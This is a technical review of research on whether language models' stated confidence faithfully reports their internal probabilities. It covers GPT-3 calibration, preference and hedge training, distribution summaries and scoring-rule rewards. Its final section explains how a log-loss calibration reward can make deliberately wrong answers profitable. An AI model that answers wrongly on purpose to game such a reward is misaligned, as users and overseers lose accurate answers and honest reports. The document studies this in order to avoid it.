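In their slides, Lin and colleagues ask what explains GPT-3's success. They say it did not simply learn to output the log-probability of its answer. They answer "Not for heuristics we tested" to whether it used simple heuristics for difficulty, and "Maybe" to whether it used features it already had before training.

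The main evidence against copying is that stated confidence did better than the log-probability on Multi-answer. But the log-probability is bound to do badly there. If asked to name any number smaller than 621, GPT-3 could spread its probability over hundreds of right answers and give "518" only 0.01, although its answer is almost certain to be right. On Multiply-divide, where only one answer is right, the log-probability does better than stated confidence (0.104 against 0.155, where lower is better). The comparison also uses the raw log-probability, while GPT-3 could have learned to adjust it from thousands of labelled examples. A fairer test would first have rescaled the log-probability using the same training set.

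The other evidence is a correlation on Multiply-divide, which Lin and colleagues call "modest" in one place and "moderate" in another. They calculated each method's Brier score on each sub-task and checked whether the methods did well and badly on the same ones. The two versions of stated confidence matched each other closely but matched the log-probability less well. However, this correlation is between the sizes of the methods' errors, not between their confidences. If GPT-3 gets half the questions in a sub-task right, writing 20% every time and writing 80% every time both give a Brier score of 0.34. Two methods can therefore have identical errors and opposite confidences, and a rescaled copy of the log-probability could have quite different errors from the original.

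Exact copying is still very unlikely, given how far apart the scores are. But if GPT-3 isn't copying its log-probabilities, its stated confidence isn't a faithful description of its output distribution. Lin and colleagues nevertheless see the result as support for the view that GPT-3 expresses uncertainty it already had, which they count as a form of honesty. Both could be true if GPT-3 has an internal estimate of whether an answer is correct, separate from the probabilities of the words it might write. Good calibration alone can't show whether that estimate existed before the training.

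### Simple cues and existing features

To test whether simple cues were enough, the researchers trained a logistic regression on the Add-subtract labels using only the number of digits, the operation and the number format. They also trained a linear probe on embeddings (lists of numbers that summarise a text) to predict whether GPT-3's answer was right. The second results table compares both with the version of stated confidence that uses names.

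| Method | Multi-answer: Brier | Multi-answer: ECE | Multiply-divide: Brier | Multiply-divide: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence (names) | 0.290 | 0.240 | 0.127 | 0.106 |
| Regression on simple cues | 0.297 | 0.312 | 0.177 | 0.185 |
| Probe on embeddings | 0.312 | 0.301 | 0.140 | 0.142 |

On Multi-answer, the regression's Brier score is nearly as good as GPT-3's, and all three are worse than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. The gap on Multiply-divide is more convincing, but the regression saw no multiplication or division in training, so it couldn't learn how hard those operations are. GPT-3 could have learned from its pretraining text that multiplying long numbers is harder than adding them. The regression therefore rules out a few cues learned from addition and subtraction as an explanation for the gap, but not a broader estimate of difficulty.

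Including the version that writes percentages would change this table considerably. Its Brier score of 0.220 on Multi-answer is far better than the regression's. On Multiply-divide, its Brier score of 0.155 is worse than the probe's, and its ECE of 0.190 is slightly worse than the regression's. A commenter on LessWrong was surprised that the percentages did well on Multi-answer but not on Multiply-divide, where counting digits should have helped.

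The probe's moderate success on Multiply-divide suggests that pretraining had already produced useful features, though Lin and colleagues call this evidence tentative. The embeddings came from a GPT-3 model fine-tuned to judge whether texts have similar meanings, while a different GPT-3 model answered the questions. The embeddings could well encode the type of question and the length of its numbers, which a probe could use to predict many of GPT-3's mistakes. Later researchers have looked for confidence signals inside the answering model.

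GPT-3 also learned quickly from examples in its prompt, without fine-tuning. For each test question, the researchers drew a new random set of Add-subtract examples, because with a fixed set the model tended to copy the most recent percentage. Calibration began to improve at 25 examples, and at 50 it was close to that of the fine-tuned model. Fifty examples cover only a tiny part of CalibratedMath, so the researchers argue that GPT-3 probably relied on features it already had. That seems right, but the features could be about how hard a sum looks, since fifty labelled sums are plenty to show that longer numbers go with lower percentages. The comparison slightly favours the prompted model, because its confidence was a weighted average of its five most probable tokens, while the fine-tuned model's confidence came from a single token.

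### What the labels can teach

The labels are the strongest reason to think GPT-3 learned to estimate difficulty. Every question in a sub-task has the same label, so a model can match the labels perfectly by recognising the sub-task and ignoring the answer. For "952 − 55", such a model would write 61% whether the answer was 897 or 907. Stopping the training early may have let GPT-3 use the answer to some extent, but the labels didn't reward this. The Brier score and ECE don't show whether GPT-3 gave right answers higher percentages than wrong answers in the same sub-task.

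More recently, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of giving right and wrong answers the same label. They trained an open model, Qwen3-8B, on one right and one wrong answer to each maths question. When both answers were labelled with the model's success rate on that question, stated confidence reached an AUROC of 0.733 on maths tests and 0.572 on other subjects. When each label was halfway between the success rate and the correctness of that answer, AUROC rose to 0.797 and 0.678. Correctness alone gave only 0.681 and 0.592, so averages seem to help as long as they aren't the whole label. These averages were over repeated attempts at one question, a much narrower group than one of GPT-3's sub-tasks.

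A more direct check is to change the answer and see whether the confidence changes. In *ADVICE*, Seo, Lim and Kim (2025) did this with two open models without special confidence training, using up to 30 sampled answers per question. The models' probabilities for the different confidence levels often barely changed from one answer to another. Training on pairs of right and wrong answers to the same question raised the AUROC of one of the models, Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.562 to 0.770 on TriviaQA. Lin and colleagues kept GPT-3's answers fixed, so their experiments can't show whether it would have written a different percentage after a different answer.

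## Training stated confidence to match answer-token probabilities

GPT-3 learned to state its confidence from graded answers, so its training never rewarded it for describing its own output distribution. Researchers can instead train a model for faithfulness by using its answer-token probability as the target for its stated confidence, whether or not the answer is correct.

Most experiments of this kind use multiple-choice questions, where the token probability of the chosen letter is almost the same as the answer probability. (Other researchers estimate the target from repeated samples, which also works for free-text answers.)

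### How far apart the two numbers are without training

Kumar, Morabito and colleagues (2024) introduced the term "confidence-probability alignment" in *Confidence Under the Hood* for the match between a model's stated confidence and its answer-token probability. They measured it in six models on five sets of multiple-choice questions. They calculated the answer-token probability by dividing the probability of the chosen option by the total for all the options. To get the stated confidence, they showed the model the question, the options and the answer, attributed the answer to "a language model", and asked how certain it was on a six-step scale from "very certain" (scored 1) to "very uncertain" (0).

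Stated confidence and answer-token probability were compared using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if both put the answers in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. GPT-4 averaged 0.42. A version of GPT-3 trained on human feedback scored between 0.25 and 0.40, while an earlier version was close to zero on every dataset. Two small open models, Phi-2 and Zephyr-7B, scored between -0.14 and 0.15 and sometimes did not state a level of certainty.

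A model's stated certainty can differ from its answer-token probability without a failure of self-knowledge. On the question "Where did you meet your best friend since Kindergarten?", GPT-4 chose "School" with a probability of 0.99 but rated its certainty at 0.20. Both numbers are reasonable, because "School" is easily the best option on the list but nobody could know the answer. The prompt requested the certainty of the answer, not the probability of the chosen option's letter.

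The size of the gap also depends heavily on how researchers measure it. Kim and Kang say the stated number, the token probability and the correctness label must describe the same answer. When they scored the dataset's reference answer instead of the model's own, the mean token score fell by 0.458 under the prompt that had produced the model's answer.

The prompt in which researchers read the token score can also change how it compares with stated confidence. Kim and Kang compared the ECE of the two scores for 20 model-dataset pairs. When they read the token score after the bare question, the two ECEs differed by 0.304 on average. Reading it in the prompt that had produced the answer changed this difference by 0.287 and, in 8 of the 20 pairs, reversed which score was better calibrated. Most of the change came from the wording of the instruction. The comparison was more stable on multiple-choice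 questions, where the difference in AUROC changed by only 0.043 on average and never reversed.

These results also suggest that a model that copied its token score perfectly would rank its answers slightly better than before but would still be overconfident. In the prompt that had produced the free-text answers, the token score had a mean AUROC of 0.757, compared with 0.702 for stated confidence. But the mean token score was higher than the model's accuracy in all 20 cases.

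### Direct Confidence Alignment

Zhang, Mayowa and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Confidence Alignment*, trained three open models to state the probability of their answer token as their confidence, without using an answer key. They first asked the model a multiple-choice question and told it to reply with a letter and the probability that the letter is correct. Suppose the model replies "B" and "95%", but the softmax probability of the letter B is 0.35. The researchers would make a second version of the reply with "35%" in place of "95%", then train the model to prefer the edited reply to the original.

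The training method is direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which learns from pairs of replies to the same prompt. Let $x$ be the prompt, $y_c$ the reply the model should prefer and $y_r$ the one it should avoid. DPO compares the model's probabilities $\pi$ with those of a frozen copy from before the training, $\pi_0$:

$$h = \log\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_c \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_r \mid x)}$$

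It then minimises $\log(1 + e^{-\beta h})$, where $\beta$ is a positive constant, so the loss falls as the preferred reply gains probability relative to the other. Zhang and colleagues used a variant called IPO to avoid overfitting. IPO minimises $(h - 1/(2\beta))^2$, so training stops raising $h$ once it reaches $1/(2\beta)$.

Both replies contain the same letter, so the letter's probability cancels out and only the numbers remain:

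$$h = \log\frac{\pi(35\% \mid x, \text{B})}{\pi_0(35\% \mid x, \text{B})} - \log\frac{\pi(95\% \mid x, \text{B})}{\pi_0(95\% \mid x, \text{B})}$$

The loss therefore gives the model no direct incentive to change its answers. It also does not depend on how close a number is to the target. If the model becomes less likely to write 95%, $h$ rises by the same amount whether the model writes 40% or 5% instead.

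The researchers built 9,348 pairs for each model, half from CosmosQA (questions about everyday stories) and half from MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects). They trained with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a network and leaves its original weights unchanged. They tested the models on new questions from both sets and on two sets not used in training, OpenBookQA (school science) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). The table gives averages over the four sets, with the gap between stated confidence and letter probability in percentage points.

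| Model | Rank correlation, before | Rank correlation, after | Mean gap, before | Mean gap, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.34 | 0.42 | 9.9 | 5.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.19 | 0.13 | 23.0 | 48.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.28 | 0.23 | 38.7 | 44.0 |

The method worked on Gemma but made the other two models worse on both measures. The standard deviation of the gap fell on average for all three models, which Zhang and colleagues count as an improvement in consistency. But if a model states the same number every time, its gap varies only as much as its letter probabilities do, so the fall may just mean that the stated numbers became less varied.

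Zhang and colleagues warn that even Gemma's improvement may be partly a collapse towards high values. Before the training, Gemma's letter probabilities and stated numbers were already mostly between 90% and 100%, so most of the preferred replies had a number in that range. A model that wrote 97% every time could also have a small mean gap, but its stated numbers would have no rank correlation with its letter probabilities. Gemma's rank correlation rose on all four sets, with the largest rise on TruthfulQA, from 0.41 to 0.51. Gemma's numbers therefore probably follow its letter probabilities a little better than before, although a correlation of 0.42 is no higher than GPT-4's average without such training, on mostly different questions.

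Gemma's results on TruthfulQA also show that a faithful report of token probabilities can be a poor guide to correctness. After the training, Gemma answered 61% of the questions correctly, but most of its stated confidence levels were still above 90%. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method is most useful when a model's token probabilities are better calibrated than its stated confidence.

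The other two models ended up stating confidences that were much too low. Mistral wrote between 40% and 50% for most questions, while its letter probabilities had become more concentrated between 75% and 100%. This could be because the loss ignores distance, so it rewards lowering a number that is too high without penalising lowering it too far.

Llama's stated numbers moved towards the 0% to 50% range. Its letter probabilities were mostly between 25% and 50% before the training and mostly above 50% afterwards. The researchers computed the targets only once, at the start, so Llama may have learned to roughly describe its old probabilities while the training was changing them.

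The training also changed the models' answers. Gemma's accuracy changed by little more than one percentage point on any set. Mistral's fell on all four sets, including from 33% to 21% on TruthfulQA. Llama's rose by 7 to 17 points, which Zhang and colleagues don't explain. They suggest that wrong answers in the training pairs may have reduced accuracy. But each wrong letter appears in both replies in a pair and cancels out, so a more likely cause is that the training altered weights the models also use to choose their answers.

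### Learning from decisions to answer or delegate

Training can bring a model's stated confidence closer to its answer-token probabilities without giving it any percentages to copy. *Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models* (2026) studied Llama-3.1-8B with two tasks. In the Explicit Confidence Task, the model states its confidence, and the researchers compare this with its uncertainty over the answer options in a separate run where it just answers the question. In the Delegate Game, the model chooses whether to answer a question or leave it to someone else.

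*Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025) introduced the Delegate Game, which was designed to discourage models from judging a question's difficulty by surface cues. After controlling for such cues, the paper found that in most cases models' decisions followed the entropy of their ordinary answers more closely than their confidence ratings did. Decisions may therefore be a better source of training examples than confidence ratings.

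Llama's stated confidence matched its uncertainty over the options better than chance even before instruction tuning. Instruction tuning improved the match, and fine-tuning with LoRA improved it further. Fine-tuning on the Delegate Game alone also improved the confidence reports, although the game's only labels were "answer" and "delegate".

A model can't learn from such labels which percentage goes with which probability. The reports and the decisions must therefore depend on some shared internal estimate that the training made easier to use. That could still be a general estimate of how hard the question is, because a model is usually less certain on hard questions.

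The researchers also found that, after training, the model's internal states while it reported its confidence contained more information about its uncertainty in the separate run. When they changed the activations along related directions, the stated confidence changed but the accuracy of the answers stayed largely intact. This intervention is much better evidence than a correlation would be that the reports depend on an internal signal of certainty, though it was tested only on one fairly small model and multiple-choice questions.

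### Token probabilities in ordinary text

Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, trained models to state the probability of a single token in a passage, which is the most literal version of the task. The title compares this ability to the bodily sense of where one's limbs are, which other people can check by looking. One question is what probability the model gave to the token after the word "cat" in an earlier message. Others cover the entropy of its prediction at that word, the third most likely token, or the most likely token that didn't follow.

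The labels in this experiment can't go out of date. The program runs the network once on the passage, the question and a template for the answer. The logits at "cat" give the correct answer for the current model, and the loss compares this answer with the model's prediction at the answer's position. Geiping argues that with old labels a model can reduce its loss only by guessing from the text, because the state the label describes no longer exists. The correct answers to most kinds of question did change considerably during training.

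A second stage used conversations the model had written itself, so that it could also answer in its own words. To discourage guessing, Geiping kept a table of the most common correct answer for each word and type of question. If the table's answer to an example was correct, that example counted only a tenth as much in training.

The main model was LFM2.5-8B-A1B, a small open model from Liquid AI. The table shows the percentage of questions it answered correctly after both stages, when it trained only on questions about its output distribution.

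| What the model had to state | Chance | Lookup table | Trained model | Trained model, where the lookup table is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the token that followed | 1.0 | 26.3 | 36.1 | 25.2 |
| Entropy, in bits | 5.6 | 21.8 | 53.8 | 52.3 |
| Most likely token that didn't follow | under 0.01 | 14.1 | 67.9 | 67.9 |
| Token at a given rank | under 0.01 | 9.1 | 38.2 | 34.6 |

Relative to the lookup table, the model did worst at stating the probability itself. It has to choose among 100 whole percentages, and a near miss counts as wrong, so its 36% accuracy understates how informative its answers are. Its 25% accuracy on questions that the table gets wrong is also far above chance, so the model learned something about the particular passage, beyond what usually follows the word "cat".

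It is less clear that the model reads its earlier probabilities. Any good language model can estimate how predictable a passage is, and Geiping didn't test whether a second model could learn to give the same answers. When a correct answer changed during training, the trained model mostly gave the new one. This fits the idea that it reads its current state, but the training used the new answers as labels, so a second model would have learned them too.

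One of Geiping's tests changes a model's internal state while keeping the text the same. Many layers of the models in the study have a router that sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks, called experts. Geiping also trained models to name the expert that the router ranked first. When two experts are almost tied, rounding errors can change which one ranks first, depending on whether the computer processes one text or several at once. The trained model usually named one of the two tied experts, but its choice between them was no better than chance. The internal difference is tiny, so the test is very demanding, but a model that works out its answer from the text would also be expected to give this result.

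Learning to report these probabilities did not clearly improve the model's confidence in whole answers. On TriviaQA, training on the output-distribution questions lowered its ECE from 0.199 to 0.181, but also lowered its AUROC from 0.782 to 0.747 and its accuracy from 68.5% to 63.2%. Its score on a test of predicting its own behaviour fell from 41.3 to 38.4.

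## Training hedges to match the spread of sampled answers

Most questions don't come with lettered options, so no single token's probability can serve as the training target. Researchers can instead sample several answers and, still without an answer key, train the model to hedge each one according to how many of the others contradict it.

In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025) applied their version of this training, Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, to three open instruction-tuned models: OLMo 2 7B, OLMo 2 13B and Tülu 3 8B.

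### From ten samples to a hedge

The training questions came from PopQA, a set of questions about often obscure people and works, such as who directed a film. The researchers sampled 10 answers to each of 5,654 questions. They used a small classifier to judge which of the other nine answers contradicted each one, and took the share that didn't as the model's confidence in it:

$$C_i = 1 - \frac{1}{9}\sum_{j \ne i} c_{ij}$$

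Here $c_{ij}$ is 1 if answer $j$ contradicts answer $i$ and 0 otherwise. An answer never contradicts itself, so including it in its own count would raise the estimate. The researchers then turned the number into a phrase, based on a review of how people interpret probability words.

| Confidence | Hedge |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.10 | impossible |
| 0.10 to 0.20 | almost impossible |
| 0.20 to 0.30 | unlikely |
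| 0.30 to 0.40 | somewhat doubtful |
| 0.40 to 0.55 | possible |
| 0.55 to 0.70 | likely |
| 0.70 to 0.80 | quite likely |
| 0.80 to 0.90 | very likely |
| 0.90 to 1 | certain |

Suppose the model gives Canberra a probability of 0.65 and Sydney 0.35, and ten samples happen to contain seven Canberras and three Sydneys. Three of the nine other answers contradict each "Canberra", so it gets a confidence of 0.67 and the hedge "likely". Seven of the nine contradict each "Sydney", so it gets 0.22 and "unlikely", although its true probability of 0.35 corresponds to "somewhat doubtful".

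Errors like this are common with so few samples. The standard error for "Sydney" is about 16 percentage points, larger than the width of any range in the table, and an answer with a probability of 0.35 gets the right hedge only about 27% of the time. Training on thousands of examples should average out some of the noise, but perhaps not all. In different samples, the tuned 13-billion-parameter OLMo wrote that it was "certain", "very likely" and "quite likely" that Woody Allen directed *Anything Else*.

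Eikema and colleagues either had another language model weave the hedge into the sentence or added "It is unlikely" at the end. In their examples of interwoven hedges, the hedge comes first, as in "It is unlikely that Bryan Elsley was the director", so the model has to state its confidence before it names anyone.

This order can change the model's answer. Suppose a model gives one director a probability of 0.40 and sixty others 0.01 each. More than half of its training examples for that question would begin "It is impossible that". If the program always picks the most probable token, the tuned model would start with those words and then name one of the sixty, although the original model would have named the most probable director. On the PopQA test, the tuned OLMo called its own answer "impossible" or "almost impossible" 54% of the time. Most readers would take such a sentence as a denial,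 not as an answer given with low confidence.

### What a faithfulness score of 0.78 means

Each answer is scored with Yona and colleagues' formula, $1 - |d - c|$. If the model calls Sydney "unlikely", a judge reads that word as $d = 0.3$, and the sampled confidence is $c = 0.35$, the answer scores $1 - |0.3 - 0.35| = 0.95$. To score a whole test set, they sort the answers into ten bins by sampled confidence and average the bins' mean scores, so that every level of confidence counts equally. Eikema and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-5 to judge both the hedges and the contradictions.

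The table gives faithfulness and then accuracy for the 13-billion-parameter OLMo. The training used only PopQA. Natural Questions consists of questions that people typed into Google.

| Version of the model | PopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.52 / 23.6% | 0.53 / 44.7% | 0.53 / 66.1% |
| Original, asked to hedge | 0.58 / 24.9% | 0.60 / 48.0% | 0.59 / 69.2% |
| Tuned, hedge in the sentence | 0.78 / 21.9% | 0.76 / 41.4% | 0.77 / 65.7% |
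| Tuned, hedge at the end | 0.73 / 23.1% | 0.74 / 41.1% | 0.74 / 64.9% |

Eikema and colleagues treat 0.5 as the score for hedges that have no relation to the model's confidence. That is true of a model that never hedges, because each bin then scores its own confidence:

$$\frac{0.05 + 0.15 + \dots + 0.95}{10} = 0.5$$

But it isn't true of every uninformative model. One that wrote "It is possible" after every answer, which a judge might read as 0.5, would miss by 0.45 in the outermost bins and by 0.05 in the middle ones:

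$$1 - \frac{0.45 + 0.35 + 0.25 + 0.15 + 0.05}{5} = 0.75$$

So 0.78 is barely above what a constant hedge can achieve, and 0.73 is below it.

However, the tuned OLMo used all nine hedges, mostly the low ones. Assigning the same hedges at random would have scored only about 0.63 (taking the middle of each hedge's range), so the model's 0.78 is decent evidence that its hedges follow its confidence. Eikema and colleagues also trained an extra output on the network to predict the confidence as a number. It scored 0.81 on PopQA, but the same correction makes this look less impressive. The predictions were never above 0.80 and seldom below 0.10, and shuffling them would have scored about 0.70.

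The gains varied by model. With interwoven hedges, the smaller OLMo reached 0.79 and Tülu reached 0.71. With the hedge at the end, Tülu reached 0.59, the same score as when it was only asked to hedge.

Prompting alone also had modest effects in *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025), which scored 16 models on ten datasets. Without a request to hedge, the models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54, mostly because they sounded sure of everything. With the best of several short prompts for each dataset, they averaged between 0.50 and 0.62.

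Liu and colleagues also tested methods for bringing confidence closer to accuracy. Two of them lowered faithfulness scores from 0.51–0.62 to 0.10–0.29, which the researchers take as a sign that calibration can damage faithfulness. Those scores are suspiciously low, because even a model that never hedges scores 0.5 if its answers fill all ten bins. The two methods may have produced confidence estimates bunched at one end of the scale. Temperature scaling, a simpler correction, raised the score in 8 of 16 comparisons and lowered it in 5.

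### Keeping the answers the same

Training a model on text containing answers also changes how likely it is to give those answers, so a report can become unfaithful while the model is learning it. If the training data paired the question about Australia only with "Canberra, likely", the probability of "Canberra" would rise from 0.65 towards 1, and the right hedge would then be "certain".

Faithful Uncertainty Tuning gets around this by training on all ten samples, including the unpopular ones. If $p(y)$ is the original probability of answer $y$ and $q(y)$ is the tuned model's, the part of the average loss that depends on the answers is

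$$-\sum_y p(y)\log q(y)$$

which is lowest when $q = p$. The training examples name Canberra about 65% of the time and Sydney about 35% of the time, so the loss gives the model no reason to change how often it names either.

Eikema and colleagues prove the corresponding fact about the data. Let $f$ be the procedure that adds a hedge to a reply and $n$ a function that extracts the reply's content, ignoring hedges. Adding a hedge doesn't change who directed the film, so

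$$n(f(y)) = n(y)$$

for every reply $y$. The hedged replies therefore have the same distribution over content as the originals.

The proof covers the relabelled samples, which the tuned model only approximates. It is trained on ten answers per question and has to generalise to new questions. The language model that adds the hedges could alter an answer by mistake. The researchers also balanced the training data across ten levels of confidence. If they did this by selecting individual answers instead of whole questions, they changed how often each answer to a question appears, and the guarantee no longer holds exactly.

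To measure the actual shift, they sampled 20 answers per PopQA question from the original OLMo and 20 from the tuned one, grouped answers with the same meaning, and computed the total variation distance:

$$\text{TVD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k|$$

where $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the shares of the two sets that fall in group $k$. If Canberra's share rises from 0.65 to 0.75 and Sydney's falls by as much, the distance is 0.10. Two sets of 20 from the same model also differ by chance, so the researchers used that distance as a baseline. They plotted the results without giving figures, and the tuned models' distances came out close to the baseline. Adding the hedge at the end moved the answers less than rewording the original model's prompt did.

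This is reassuring, but the test is not very sensitive. The model's answers to PopQA questions vary so much that even two sets from the same model overlap poorly, which could hide a moderate shift. The automatic grouping also matched a manual one only moderately, with an adjusted Rand index of 0.48 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

Accuracy fell by 0.4 to 3.6 percentage points (Eikema and colleagues write 0.5 to 3.6, but their table has a fall of 0.4 on TriviaQA). The largest losses were on Natural Questions, where accuracy was nearly 7 points lower than the original model's when that model was asked to hedge. An answer counted as right if the correct name appeared anywhere in it, even after "It is impossible that".

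The hedges could be faithful to the original model, whose samples supplied the labels, or to the tuned model, which writes the hedges. Eikema and colleagues don't say outright which model's samples they used for scoring, but they almost certainly used the tuned model's, since they checked the contradiction judge on that model's samples and told the judge to strip hedges from both answers before comparing them. The tuned model's samples are the right ones to use because users get their answers from that model.

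### Summarising the whole distribution

A hedge on a single answer, such as "Canberra", leaves out the other answers the model might have given. In *SelfReflect*, Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model can describe all of its likely answers in one piece of text, such as "It's probably Canberra, but it could be Sydney".

To score such a summary, they sample a new answer from the model, blank out a word and ask a judge model to fill it in. The judge does this once with the summary in its prompt and once with 50 sampled answers instead. If the summary contains the same information as the samples, the judge's probabilities for the missing word should be the same both times. The score is the average distance between the two sets of probabilities, so lower is better. Complete summaries scored better than slightly incomplete ones in 93% of pairs, and the scores agreed with people's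 preferences almost as well as people agreed with each other.

Kirchhof and colleagues tested 20 models on three sets of factual questions. The table shows four of them, with scores in thousandths.

| Model | Plain answer | Asked to list its possible answers | Asked to reason, then list them | Shown 20 of its own samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91 | 94 | 96 | 84 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 100 | 113 | 120 | 96 |
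| Ministral 8B | 107 | 106 | 105 | 100 |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning | 103 | not tested | 104 | 89 |

Without samples, almost no model did better than it did with a plain answer. Three small models improved by 1 or 2 points, and many got worse. The plain answer is hard to beat because on many questions (71% for Gemma 3 27B) a model gives the same answer every time, so there is nothing to add.

The models mostly failed by listing alternatives that they would hardly ever give as answers. Asked when the artist Tatsuo Miyajima had his first solo exhibition, Qwen2.5 72B answered 1988 in all ten printed samples, but its summary added that it might have been 1986. This model's summaries listed several options about 67% of the time when its samples agreed and 85% of the time when they disagreed. Kirchhof and colleagues call listing several options nearly independent of whether the samples agree. That is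 slightly too strong, but the summaries are clearly a poor guide to whether the model's answers vary.

Showing a model its own samples improved the score for 19 of the 20 models, by 4 to 14 points. As with P(True), the samples put the output distribution into the prompt as text, which language models are good at summarising. For Qwen2.5 72B, the summaries scored about as well as those that people wrote from samples. The models can therefore summarise their likely answers when given samples, but they cannot determine those answers without generating them.

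Longer reasoning might partly serve the same purpose, since a model can go through candidate answers before it settles on one. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma found that forcing DeepSeek R1-32B to reason at length before answering made its stated confidence much more useful, even on simple factual questions. This is consistent with the results for reasoning models in *SelfReflect*, because a single confidence score can improve even if the reasoning lists the alternatives in the wrong proportions.

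Kirchhof and colleagues also tried to train the ability by fine-tuning Qwen3 8B on 10,000 summaries it had written while it could see its sampled answers. They then asked it for summaries without showing it the samples. After 20 passes through summaries for Natural Questions, its score on the training questions improved from 93 to 87 (lower is better). On new questions from the same set it went from 94 to 93, and on TriviaQA it worsened from 95 to 98. Direct preference optimisation, with plain answers as the rejected replies, didn't help either. The model seems to have memorised individual summaries.

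This failed even though a similar recipe taught OLMo to hedge. The comparison is loose because the models and scores differ, but the tasks also differ. A model may be able to choose between "likely" and "unlikely" just by estimating how familiar the film or the proposed director is, but to write that the answer could also be Sydney, it has to know which other answers it would give. The success of Faithful Uncertainty Tuning is therefore compatible with the model using a separate predictor of how much its samples will disagree.

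### A failed attempt on Gemma 3 4B and its repair

Whether a model learns to express doubt can depend on its training examples. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) preregistered the procedure and success criteria, then trained Google's Gemma 3 4B to write a percentage after its answer. Before training, the model stated near-maximum confidence in 98% of its TriviaQA answers, and its AUROC was 0.554.

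Cacioli sampled 10 answers to each of 2,000 other TriviaQA questions and set the target percentage by how many were correct, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Each training example paired the model's most common answer with this percentage. The registered plan kept only questions whose most common answer was correct, to avoid teaching the model wrong answers.

That rule removed nearly all the examples of doubt. The model got all ten samples right on 963 questions, all ten wrong on 729, and a mix of right and wrong on only 308. The filter kept 1,107 questions, most with a target of 95%, so the model could reduce its loss by writing 95% regardless of the question. AUROC fell to 0.509 and accuracy fell from 57.2% to 49.6%, so the experiment failed by its registered criteria.

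Cacioli then dropped the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions, an exploratory step that was not in the registered plan. AUROC rose to 0.774, above the 0.701 from the entropy of the model's first answer token. A control model trained on the same answers with shuffled percentages stayed at 0.501, which shows that the gain depended on matching the percentages to the questions.

The repaired model almost always wrote 5% or 95%. Its 5% answers were right 22% of the time and its 95% answers 77% of the time, so both stated probabilities were about 18 points too extreme. The model had learned to sort its answers into two groups. This is unsurprising, since 85% of the training questions had one of the two extreme targets.

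Cacioli's targets count correct samples, so they require an answer key, as the targets for P(IK) do, although Cacioli describes them as coming from the model's own samples and not from an outside source of correctness. If Gemma gave the wrong answer "Sydney" ten times out of ten, Cacioli's target would be 5%, while Faithful Uncertainty Tuning would mark the answer "certain". The experiment therefore trains the model to predict correctness and provides little evidence about faithfulness. Other researchers start from agreement between samples and then correct it for accuracy.

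One of the study's comparisons is also flawed because it relies on the answer key. Cacioli reports an AUROC of 0.999 for the ten samples and concludes that the trained model lost about 22.5% of their information. But the 0.999 comes from counting how many samples were correct, and that count already contains the grades it is supposed to predict. The share of samples that agree with each other would be a fairer benchmark, because computing it doesn't require the answer key.

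Accuracy on TriviaQA fell by 7.5 points in the repaired version, almost exactly as much as in the filtered one, so the wrong answers in the training data probably didn't cause the drop. On MMLU, which the training didn't include, accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, although the model also began to format its answers differently. Changes this large make the higher AUROC harder to interpret, because the model may have become better at judging its answers or may now give answers that are easier to judge. Cacioli suggests training the model to reproduce its original answer word for word and add only the percentage.

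## Rewarding stated confidence with scoring rules

Training on fixed labels requires a target confidence for every answer, which researchers usually estimate from many samples. With a proper scoring rule, they only need to know whether each answer was right.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) added such a rule to the reinforcement learning that teaches models to reason. That training normally gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a careful answer, and the model has no reason to express doubt. The paper's method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), also subtracts the squared error of the stated confidence from the reward.

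### How the RLCR reward works

If $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

$$R = y - (q - y)^2$$

A right answer earns $1 - (1-q)^2$ and a wrong one earns $-q^2$. For an answer with a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p\bigl[1 - (1-q)^2\bigr] - (1-p)\,q^2 = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

The last term is zero when $q = p$, so the model maximizes its expected reward, at $p^2$, by stating the true probability. An answer with a 60% chance of being right receives an average reward of 0.36 if the model states 60%, but only 0.27 if it states 90%.

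Since $p^2$ rises with $p$, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. However, improving accuracy on hard questions adds little reward. Raising the chance of success from 10% to 20% adds 0.03 to the expected reward, compared with 0.10 under the ordinary reward for correctness. Raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17.

### Why log loss can reward wrong answers

Logarithmic loss is also a proper scoring rule, but combining it with a reward for correctness can make it profitable to answer wrongly on purpose. The expected reward for an honest report becomes

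$$p + p\ln p + (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

An answer with a 50% chance of being right scores 0.5 − 0.69, or about −0.19, on average. A deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 scores 0, because the model correctly predicted that the answer would be wrong.

Damani and colleagues prove a general condition for avoiding this. If $S(p, y)$ is the penalty for stating $p$ when the outcome is $y$, then higher accuracy never lowers the expected reward as long as

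$$S(p,1) - S(p,0) \le 1$$

for every $p$. With squared error, the left side is $1 - 2p$, which never exceeds 1. With log loss it is $\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$, which grows without limit as $p$ approaches 0.

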